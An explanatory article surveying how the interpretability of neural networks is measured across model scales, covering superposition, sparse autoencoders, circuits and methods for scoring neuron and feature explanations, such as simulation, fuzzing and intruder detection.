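# Measuring How Interpretable a Neural Network Is Across Model Scales

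## What does it mean to say that one network is more interpretable than another?

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants are called parameters or weights. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good. Engineers choose this procedure but not what the network learns, and they can see every number in the network and still not know why it produced a particular sentence. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

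Making a network larger could also make it easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) explain the reasoning in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* before testing it. A larger network has more internal parts, so it can have a separate part for each thing it has learned, and a part with one job is easier to interpret than a part with five. Researchers have since reached different conclusions, partly because they measured different things.

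### What there is to explain

A small example can explain most of the vocabulary. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code to predict the next token, which is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. In one test, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

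For every token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations, and a neuron is a position in that list. Gao and colleagues found two neurons in the first layer that matter for closing strings. One has a positive activation on an opening quotation mark, single or double, so they named it a quote detector. The other has a positive activation on a double mark and a negative activation on a single one.

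A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "a quotation mark opens here". In this network the feature lines up with a single neuron, but that is often not true in other networks. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that features correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of a layer's neurons, and that a single neuron is the simplest case. They also described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated things, is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network's later computations harder to follow, because if one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

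The leading explanation for this is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three features. It can assign the features three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each direction has a clear meaning but neither neuron does. When one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5, which the network can discard by setting negative values to zero. If two features are active at strength 1, they each read 0.5, and if all three are, they all read 0. The scheme therefore works only if few features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

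Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which developed the idea in very small networks, expresses confidence that the basic phenomenon also occurs in real ones but much less certainty about the geometry. Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for every feature.

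If features are directions, one needs a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Write $h$ for the activations at one token and $z$ for the strengths of the dictionary features. The SAE computes $z$ from $h$ and then rebuilds $h$ from $z$ as $\hat{h}$. In its standard form, training minimises

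$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. The dictionary size is the number of features available, and L0 is the number active on a token. An ordinary network might spread the quote detector over many neurons, but an SAE could in principle recover it as one dictionary feature. Researchers can also run the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations, so that the SAE acts as a sparse replacement for that part of the network.

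A circuit is a set of parts, such as neurons or features, and connections that researchers claim produces a behaviour. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons, a quote detector and a quote-type neuron, feed an attention head, which is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The quote detector determines which earlier token the head reads from, and the quote-type neuron supplies the value the head carries forward. At the end of the string, that value makes the model more likely to predict the correct closing quotation mark.

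Researchers test such a claim by ablation, which means replacing a part's activity with something uninformative, such as zero, its average, or its value on another input. Gao and colleagues froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation over the training text, and the model still did the task. When they ablated the circuit's nodes and left the rest alone, performance fell badly. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of a behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

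### The numbers that turn an explanation into a score

Suppose somebody proposes a description of the quote detector. To check it, take six tokens (the figures here are invented): two opening double quotation marks, one opening single mark, a comma, a bracket and a variable name. The neuron's activations on them are 5, 4, 3, 0, 0 and 0. Now treat the description as a prediction of where the neuron will be active. Precision is the share of the predicted tokens on which the neuron really is active. Recall is the share of the neuron's active tokens that the description predicted. Pearson correlation compares the two whole lists, predicted and actual:

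$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation on token $i$, $p_i$ the prediction, and a bar marks an average. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for predictions that have no linear relation to the activations. Multiplying all the predictions by ten leaves it unchanged.

| Description of the neuron | Precision | Recall | Pearson correlation |
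|---|---|---|---|
| "opening quotation marks" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| "opening double quotation marks" | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| "punctuation" | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

A description that is too narrow still has perfect precision, and one that is too broad still has perfect recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron for pets, which "dog" describes with perfect precision and "animal" with perfect recall. Both mistakes lower the correlation. Even the correct description has a correlation below 1, because a yes-or-no prediction doesn't distinguish an activation of 5 from one of 3.

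Circuits and sparse replacements need another number, since the question there is how well the network still works. Cross-entropy loss is the standard one. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average over the text:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gives each of the two closing marks a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token. Gao and colleagues trimmed their circuits to the smallest size that kept the loss on a task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Downstream loss is the same loss measured over ordinary text after a researcher swaps part of a network for a sparse replacement.

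### Six things that every measurement fixes

Each of these numbers depends on how it was measured as well as on the network. Oikarinen and colleagues put 19 published methods of evaluating such descriptions into one framework and trace the differences between them to four choices: the formula, the source of the labels, how finely the activations are recorded, and the test data. For comparing networks of different sizes, it helps to divide the choices slightly differently, into six.

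1. The unit, or the internal part under explanation. It can be a neuron, a direction, a dictionary feature or a whole circuit. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, scored the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then searched the same network for directions that were easier to describe. According to the course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, the neurons of one layer averaged 0.147 and the directions found there 0.718. The search optimised the directions for that very score, which accounts for some of the gap, but the network had not changed at all.

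2. The form of the explanation. Bills and colleagues used a short piece of English. Other studies use a set of example images, a circuit diagram, or a map of the pixels that counted for and against a decision, which is the form that *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) tests on eleven networks. A form can be too small for its subject. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a web summary that shares its title with the paper by Bills and colleagues, concedes that some neurons may behave in ways no short description could capture.

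3. Who writes it. This is the explainer, and it may be a person or another model; Bills and colleagues used GPT-4. A poor explanation can come from a confusing neuron or from a weak explainer, and the score alone does not separate the two.

4. Who tests it, and by what formula. A simulator, again often a language model, reads the description and predicts activations, and the correlation with the real ones becomes the explanation score. Zimmermann and colleagues instead showed people two images and asked which one activates the unit more strongly. With two options, blind guessing is right half the time. A result of 0.5 is therefore worthless on their scale and quite respectable as a correlation.

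5. On which data. Gao and colleagues checked whether the nodes in their string-closing circuit kept the same meaning over the whole of the training text, away from the little task on which they had found them. Some did and some did not. Anyone who tested only on the task would have rated those nodes equally clear.

6. With what budget. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each circuit that they worked through by hand. A budget also has to go somewhere in particular. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of how well people can interpret vision models, reports a pilot on 80 neurons of one such model, DINOv2.

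Averages over random draws of ten of the 80 neurons varied by about 0.03 around the full result of 0.556, while averages over draws of 60 varied by about 0.006. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* concludes that measuring more neurons roughly is better than measuring a few carefully. Some of the narrowing occurs because 60 neurons make up most of the pool of 80, so their average will almost always be close to the pool's. The uncertainty about all the neurons in the model must be larger.

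A comparison across sizes is fair only if the researcher holds each of these six constant or varies it on purpose. Some are hard to hold constant because they have no single constant value. GPT-2 has 307,200 neurons, according to OpenAI's summary. At one minute each, a person would need 5,120 hours to look at them all, and a network with ten times as many neurons would take ten times as long. Should the researcher allow the same number of hours per neuron, or the same number per network? The first makes the larger network take much longer to study, and the second leaves more of it unexamined. Dictionary size raises the same difficulty, because a fixed number of SAE features that is ample for a small network may be too few for a large one.

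### Three meanings of "larger"

Scale is also ambiguous. It can mean the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, or the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Compute grows roughly with the product of the other two, so a researcher can hold it fixed by training a larger network on fewer tokens.

The three measures of size can give very different results. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs with about 8 billion parameters. Its main training run covered 1.2 trillion tokens, and a second stage added 150 billion. The paper compares it with open models that have a similar number of parameters but took between 2 and 16 times as much compute to train.

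Zimmermann and colleagues designed their study to separate model size from dataset size. Their networks range from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and they separately compared networks trained on about a million images with counterparts trained on 400 million. A parameter count can also be ambiguous. In the sparsest networks that Gao and colleagues trained, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, and the total and nonzero counts can vary independently.

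### Three results that seem to conflict

Bills and colleagues found that neurons' explanation scores fell as the language model being explained grew. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people's accuracy in predicting what activates a vision unit was about the same across nine networks. Madsen and colleagues found that interpretability measures built into a model's training improved as compute rose a thousandfold.

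All three findings can be true. Bills and colleagues had one language model describe neurons, unmodified after training, and test the descriptions. Zimmermann and colleagues showed people pictures without descriptions. Madsen and colleagues trained their networks to represent concepts from a predetermined list, then measured, among other things, how accurately the networks predicted those concepts. One would expect that accuracy to improve with more training whether or not anything else in the network became clearer. The findings also define scale differently: the first uses the size of the subject model, the second both parameters and training images, and the third compute. Two of these findings could contradict each other only if they concerned the same kind of unit, tested in the same way, in networks that differ in the same sense of size, and no two of them meet all these conditions.

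## How is a written explanation of a neuron or feature scored?

Bills and colleagues reported that explanation scores fall as the subject model grows. They produced those scores in three steps: explain, simulate and score. Most later methods keep the first step and change the other two, usually because simulation takes a lot of compute.

### Explain, simulate and score

Bills and colleagues first ran GPT-2 XL over 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded every neuron's activation on every token, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). For each neuron, Bills and colleagues then showed GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, listing each token with its activation. (Atkinson and Feucht instead report 50,000 excerpts and the top 20.) GPT-4 then wrote a short description of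 what the neuron responds to.

The format of the prompt given to the explainer can change the score. Lee and colleagues gave a weaker explainer, GPT-3.5, the plain text followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens. With the same neurons and simulator, this raised the average score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. The format made no significant difference when GPT-4 was the explainer.

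In the second step, another instance of GPT-4 acts as the simulator. It gets the description and a new excerpt, without any activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token from the description and the text up to that point.

The third step compares the predictions with the real activations. According to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), OpenAI's code calculates the Pearson correlation from the previous section over the tokens of all the excerpts together. Some of the excerpts contain the neuron's strongest activations and the rest are random. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so random excerpts alone would leave little to predict.

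A 2024 post by EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source interpretability tools, discusses a feature that activates on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The example below uses invented activations for this feature on two excerpts of four tokens each.

| | They | won't | stop | talking | The | bus | stop | closed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
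| Real activation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Simulated from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Simulated from "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Same value throughout each excerpt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

The real activations average 1.5 and those in the second row average 2. Multiplying the two deviations from these averages at each token and adding the products gives 66. The squared deviations add up to 68 and 104, so the correlation is $66/\sqrt{68\times104}$, or 0.78.

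The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it loses points only because the second excerpt is about a bus stop. If that excerpt had lacked the word, both descriptions would have scored 0.97. EleutherAI's main objection to simulation is that it rewards recall much more than precision, because randomly chosen text seldom contains cases like the bus stop, which show that a description is too broad.

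The prediction in the last row doesn't depend on the words. It is activity throughout the first excerpt and none in the second, and it still scores 0.51. Chen found the same effect in OpenAI's published data. GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.160 on a sample of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, while giving every token the true average activation of its excerpt would have scored 0.288. That requires knowing the true activations, but the published files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first, and a rule that predicts activity throughout those five and nowhere else scores 0.227.

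GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used that rule. But the result does show that zero is too low a baseline, since a simulator can beat it by recognising roughly which excerpts are relevant, without knowing which tokens matter. A fairer control is to give the simulator another neuron's description. When Chen did this with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among a fixed set of answers, its average fell from 0.197 to 0.017, which is good evidence that the descriptions carry information about their neurons. It is less clear whether Jev is a better simulator than GPT-4. Given the same descriptions and excerpts, Jev had a higher Pearson correlation, but its advantage disappeared under a correlation that uses only the rank order of the activations.

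### Ablation scoring

Correlation was a substitute for a measure that Bills and colleagues considered better. In ablation scoring, the researcher puts the simulated activations into the subject model in place of the real ones and measures how much its predictions of the next token change. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

$$\text{score}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

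In this formula, $m(x)$ is the model's next-token probabilities at each position in the text $x$. The numerator uses $m(x,n=s(x))$, the probabilities when neuron $n$ takes its simulated activations, and the denominator uses $m(x,n=\mu)$, the probabilities when the neuron always takes its average value $\mu$. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. AvgJSD averages it over the tokens, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over texts.

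If the simulated activations shift the model's output by 0.002 on this measure and the constant average shifts it by 0.010, the score is 0.8. A perfect simulation scores 1. A simulation that shifts the output as much as the constant average does scores 0, and one that shifts it more scores below 0.

Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute. For every neuron, the researcher has to rerun the subject model twice on each excerpt, once with the simulated activations and once with the average, whereas correlation scoring can reuse the activations from the first run. Bills and colleagues found that correlation tracked the ablation score reasonably well and mostly used correlation.

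The ablation score has the advantage of weighting each mistake by its effect on the rest of the network, so an error with no effect doesn't lower the score. However, neither score shows what purpose a neuron serves. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might signal to later layers that the next word needs a capital letter, or might count sentences. The description "full stops" would score well on both measures in either case.

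### The results for GPT-2 XL

GPT-4 wrote a description for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. A correlation of 0.8 means that a straight-line fit to the simulated activations accounts for 64% of the variance in the real ones. At 0.16, the average in Chen's sample, the fit accounts for under 3%.

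OpenAI judged most of the well-explained neurons to be not very interesting. Lee and colleagues note that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons are mostly in the early layers, and Atkinson and Feucht report that scores decline with depth.

Bills and colleagues also compared GPT-4's descriptions with a lookup table, which stores a neuron's average activation for each token and predicts that value wherever the token appears. The table has one entry for "stop", so it would predict the same activation for that token in "won't stop" and "bus stop". A neuron that the table predicts badly must depend on context, and the comparison helped to find such neurons. According to OpenAI's list of contributions, it helped to find many non-trivial ones, including neurons for similes.

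A high score could also come from a description that GPT-4 can use but a person can't. To check for this, Bills and colleagues had people compare descriptions, and the people preferred the ones that scored well.

### Detection and fuzzing

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, so simulating each one token by token is impractical. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier for whether the feature is active. They argue that this is most of what there is to predict, because a feature is inactive on nearly all text.

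In detection, the scorer reads the description and a short text and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the text. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the scorer judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. EleutherAI's first version drew seven activating texts from each tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, marked five of them correctly, and marked randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two.

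Both methods use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive examples that the scorer accepts and the share of negative examples that it rejects. The two groups often differ in size, which can make plain accuracy misleading. EleutherAI's detection test used 50 activating texts and 20 others, so a scorer that always answered "yes" would be right 71% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing.

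Paulo and colleagues estimated what each method costs for 100,000 features, with 100 texts per feature and Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, as the scorer:

| Method | What the scorer does | Chance level | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, token by token | Predicts an activation for every token | 0 | $18,700 |
| Simulation, all at once | Predicts every activation in a single pass | 0 | $3,600 |
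| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens fit the description | 0.5 | $676 |
| Detection | Judges whether the text activates the feature | 0.5 | $588 |
| Embedding | Ranks texts by their similarity to the description | 0.5 | about $50 |

The form of simulation that uses less compute requires the probabilities that the simulator assigns to the tokens in its own prompt, which the companies behind the strongest closed models don't provide. Embedding uses a much smaller model, with 400 million parameters, to turn the description and the texts into lists of numbers, which are then compared. Its score is the probability that an activating text ranks above a non-activating one. A fifth method, surprisal, uses the same kind of score but tests whether the description makes activating texts easier for a language model to predict.

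To check whether the scores were meaningful, Paulo and colleagues had people rate on a four-point scale how well descriptions fitted particular texts, using 81 descriptions and 700 texts in total. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59), surprisal (0.34) and embedding (0.32).

Detection and fuzzing can score the same description differently. A description that names the right token but omits the context can do well on fuzzing, because the marks show where to look, and worse on detection. Like simulation, both can overrate broad descriptions if the non-activating texts are random. For example, testing the description "the word 'stop'" requires texts about bus stops, which random sampling rarely supplies.

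In fuzzing, the position of the marks can also reveal whether they are correct. Chen studied fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features and their descriptions. The site had cropped each activating text around its strongest token, so the correct marks nearly always included the middle of the window, and the incorrect ones almost never did. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the description, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the original scoring.

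The site had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the incorrect marks were at random positions instead, the rule's score drops to 0.880 and its lead over the models is no longer significant. A second rule, which only counts the marks, scores 0.969 and doesn't depend on that reconstruction. There is little sign that the language models used the middle-token shortcut, because they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. It is still unclear whether they used the number of marks. Even so, a fuzzing score of 0.84 is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the description can score higher.

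### Generation and purity

Another method, generation scoring, has a language model write ten texts that should activate the feature if the description is right. The score is the number that do. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" would lead to some texts about bus stops, which wouldn't activate the feature. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" would score ten out of ten despite leaving out "won't". Generation scoring therefore catches descriptions that are too broad but misses those that are too narrow. EleutherAI tried it on 300 descriptions and found that a significant fraction produced no activating text, though sometimes the cause may be the model writing the texts rather than the description.

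The input score in *SAEExplainer* (2026) adds a control. A model writes five texts that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and the researchers compare the two sets' average peak activation. A useless description should give about the same average for both.

Purity is usually the share of a feature's strongest activations that fit the description. If half of the strongest activations come after "won't", the description "'stop' after 'don't'" has a purity of about one half. The chance level is the share of all texts that fit the description, which is tiny for a specific description and large for a vague one. A person or model has to judge each text, so measuring purity takes about as much work as detection.

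### Scoring by intervention

Some features are easier to describe by what they do to the output than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, that makes the model produce words about reputation. The inputs that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was 0.6, not far above chance.

Their intervention score tests a description of such an effect. The subject model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once while the researcher alters the feature. A second language model, the scorer, then estimates how probable the description is given each continuation:

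$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i\sim G_I(x)}[\log p_M(z\mid i)]-\mathbb{E}_{g\sim G(x)}[\log p_M(z\mid g)]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $z$ is the description and $M$ is the scorer. $G_I(x)$ is the distribution of continuations with the intervention, and $G(x)$ is the distribution without it. If the continuations with the intervention are full of words about reputation, the description "words about reputation" becomes more probable and $S$ is positive. A description unrelated to the effect should score about 0. Scoring requires generating two continuations per prompt and running the scorer on both.

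A strong enough intervention can make the model repeat the same few words whatever the prompt, an effect that is very easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare scores only between interventions of equal strength, measuring strength by how far each one shifts the model's next-token probabilities. Features from a trained SAE scored higher than features from an SAE with random weights. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so a feature that looks uninterpretable by fuzzing may still have a clear effect on the output.

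### Scoring without a written explanation

All of these scores depend on the quality of the description as well as on the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, do without the description and count a feature as interpretable if a person who has seen examples can tell activating texts from non-activating ones, even if they can't describe the pattern.

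Their main test is intruder detection. The judge sees five texts of 32 tokens, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick out the fifth, the intruder. The four come from the same tenth of the range of activation strengths and have marks on their active tokens, while the intruder has marks on random tokens. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

The researchers did the test themselves on 105 features from SAEs for SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. They were right 64% of the time, and 78% when the texts came from the strongest tenth. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same test, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. It tended to score a little lower than they did, which suggests it wasn't relying on patterns people can't see.

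Intruder detection can also test the assumption behind detection and fuzzing that a feature is either on or off. Paulo and Belrose gave Llama 3.1 70B five texts that all activated the same feature, one of them at a different strength. If most features were simply on or off and had one meaning, Llama could only guess which text was the odd one out. It found the right text 51% of the time when four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, so a yes-or-no score misses something about many features.

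The evidence that leaving out the description gives better agreement with people is weaker. Paulo and Belrose, who designed the intruder test, served as its human judges and compared their own scores with those of several methods. Intruder detection by a language model had a correlation of 0.75 with their scores, ordinary fuzzing, which uses a description, had 0.77, and detection had 0.48. Another method without descriptions, which needs less computation, checks whether an embedding model assigns similar numbers to the activating texts. Its correlation was 0.42, rising to 0.78 after extra training of the embedding model.

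Scoring a feature without a description removes the need for an explainer but still requires a capable judge. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, found the intruder only 27% of the time on features where larger models and people did far better.

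## Do explanation scores fall because larger networks are harder, or because the explainer is too weak?

Bills and colleagues varied the size of the subject model, the explainer and the simulator in turn. According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, scores "plummet" as the subject model grows and rise slowly as the explainer grows. Larger simulators also did better but still fell short of human performance.

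Explanation scores fall as the subject network grows, and this is the main evidence from written explanations that larger networks are harder to interpret. OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain, which could lower a larger network's average simply because it has more layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and GPT-2 XL has 48. If, hypothetically, neurons in the first 12 layers of any network scored 0.3 and all later neurons scored 0.1, the 12-layer network would average 0.3 and the 48-layer network 0.15, even though the first 12 layers score the same in both.

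Depth doesn't affect explanation scores the same way in every network, however. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues described every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, and the pattern was the same with three different explainers. Paulo and colleagues, who scored SAE features, found lower scores in the first few layers and little change after that. Later layers may therefore be harder to explain in GPT-2 but not in networks generally.

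A software error also affected the original data. According to an August 2023 notice in the project's code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the researchers had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation. The models behaved almost identically, but the neurons' activations differed. There is no obvious reason this would produce a trend with model size, but it makes small differences between scores less trustworthy.

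### Every score depends on three models

Bills and colleagues defined the explanation score as a measure of a language model's ability to compress and reconstruct a neuron's activations using natural language, according to *大语言模型的解释*, a set of Chinese notes that quotes their paper. By that definition, the score measures the models doing the explaining as well as the neuron. In symbols,

$$s(M,E,S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} r\big(a_u,\;S(E(u))\big).$$

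Here $u$ runs over the $n$ neurons tested in the subject model $M$, and $a_u$ is the list of neuron $u$'s real activations. $E(u)$ is the explainer's description of the neuron, $S(E(u))$ is the list of activations the simulator predicts from that description, and $r$ is the correlation between the real and predicted activations.

If an explainer's description included the word "stop" but left out the "don't" or "won't" before it, the "stop" feature would look harder to interpret than it is. The simulator also affects the score. Chen got a higher average score with Jev than with GPT-4 using the same descriptions.

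The table below uses invented numbers to show how this can affect a comparison of network sizes. The simulator is the same throughout.

| Subject model | Weak explainer | Medium explainer | Strong explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Large | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Three researchers could measure the same networks correctly and find different trends, depending on which explainer they use. One who uses the weak explainer for every network sees scores fall from 0.30 to 0.10 as the networks grow. One who uses the weak explainer for the small network and the strong one for the large network sees scores rise from 0.30 to 0.40. One who uses the strong explainer throughout sees no change.

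The diagonal is the relevant comparison for judging how well people can explain a new model with the best tools available when it comes out. OpenAI's hope for the method depends on the trend along this diagonal. It argued that the method would keep pace with AI development because more capable models would write better explanations.

The strong explainer's scores are more useful for learning about the networks themselves, but only if an even stronger explainer would give the same scores. We can't tell from the table whether it would. A better explainer might raise the large network's score to 0.60 and leave the small one's at 0.40, or it might raise only the small network's score.

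Varying one model at a time fills in only one row and one column of such a table, so it does not show whether a better explainer helps more on larger subjects. That information is needed to decide between the two explanations of the fall. In the invented table, replacing the weak explainer with the strong one adds 0.10 for the small network and 0.30 for the large one, so the weak explainer accounts for the entire fall. If it had added 0.10 for both, the fall would have been just as steep with the strong explainer, and the networks would be the more likely cause.

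Some of the low scores for GPT-2 XL were due to the explainer, GPT-4. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, and that scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanations. GPT-4 fell short even though, by an estimate that Atkinson and Feucht cite, it has about 1.75 trillion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-2 XL. These results don't show whether GPT-4 fell further short when explaining larger networks.

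### Why a larger subject could be harder to explain

Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting from the text alone when a feature will be active requires approximating everything the subject model computes before that feature. This may be difficult if the subject is highly capable and is doing a difficult task. For example, a feature might activate on the first wrong step in a mathematical proof. The description "the first wrong step in a proof" is short and correct, but a simulator that can't check proofs will score badly with it. The explainer also has to recognise that the steps in its examples are wrong, or it will write something like "mathematical text".

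This difficulty comes partly from the form of explanation. OpenAI's method describes a neuron only as a function of the original text. Suppose a neuron in layer 30 is active when two features of layer 29 are both active. The neuron is easy to describe in terms of those features, but a description in terms of the text has to account for what the first 29 layers did. A larger network could therefore score lower even if each of its layers did something simple.

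The network being explained also affects the scores. OpenAI found that scores improved when it trained subject models with different activation functions. This shows that some networks are easier for GPT-4 to describe than others, but OpenAI compared designs, so the result doesn't show the effect of size.

### Later evidence on explainers and scorers

Paulo and colleagues tried several explainers on SAE features, and the larger explainers scored higher. The gains seemed to be shrinking, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions scored little better than those of Llama 3.1 70B, and both were about as good as human-written descriptions.

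The explainer may no longer have been what limited the scores. With Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer, the median fuzzing score on features of Gemma 2 9B was 0.76, against 0.51 for random descriptions. If better explainers can't raise that score much, the remaining gap to a perfect score might come from the features or from the limits of a short description.

Other explanations are possible. Paulo and colleagues developed their prompts with Llama and note that Claude might have done better with prompts designed for it. The scorer may also have been unable to use a more precise description. Even if stronger explainers no longer raise scores for these features, they might still do so for features of a much larger model.

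The choice of scorer mattered more for some tests than others. Smaller scorers gave lower scores, even on detection and fuzzing. But Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same descriptions similar detection and fuzzing scores, while Claude gave higher simulation scores. In simulation, the scorer must predict an activation for every token, so a stronger model has more room to do better. The scorer's limits would therefore have less effect on a comparison of subject models of different sizes if it used detection or fuzzing with a large enough scorer.

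Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to act as the simulator. They gave it descriptions of neurons together with text, and trained it to predict each neuron's real activation on each token as a whole number from 0 to 10. They first trained a simulator on descriptions chosen at random from an explainer's output. They then used it to choose the best description of each neuron in a new sample, and trained a second simulator on those descriptions.

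To compare automatic descriptions with human ones, the researchers had the most successful of four experts, who was also one of the researchers, describe 100 random neurons. The expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron and could revise each one after seeing the simulator's score. The automatic explainer wrote 25 per neuron. The researchers kept the best description from each and tested it on new text. They then repeated the scoring with a second simulator, Llama 3.1 70B, which was given a prompt but no special training.

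| Descriptions | Trained simulator, 8 billion parameters | Prompted simulator, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, best of 25 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.34 |

Replacing the human descriptions with the automatic ones raised the average score by 0.04 to 0.06. Replacing the prompted simulator with the trained one, while keeping the same neurons and descriptions, raised it by more than 0.2. The trained simulator was also the smaller model, so parameter count is a poor measure of how strong a simulator is.

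The same was true of explainers. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, then trained it on the highest-scoring ones. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on descriptions by the improved GPT-4o mini, did slightly better than that model. To hold the explainer's strength constant, or increase it in step with the subject network, a researcher has to measure that strength on the task.

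A higher score from a trained simulator isn't necessarily a more accurate one. Choi and colleagues warn that training could teach the simulator connections between descriptions and activations that people can't follow, so that it scores descriptions highly even when they are less useful to people. This simulator also started as a copy of the subject model and was trained on the real activations of that model's neurons, so it may have learned how those neurons usually behave, whatever the description. Giving it another neuron's description, as Chen did with Jev, would help to check this. The prompted simulator doesn't have this problem, and it still scored the automatic descriptions higher on 65 of the 100 neurons, compared with 75 for the trained one.

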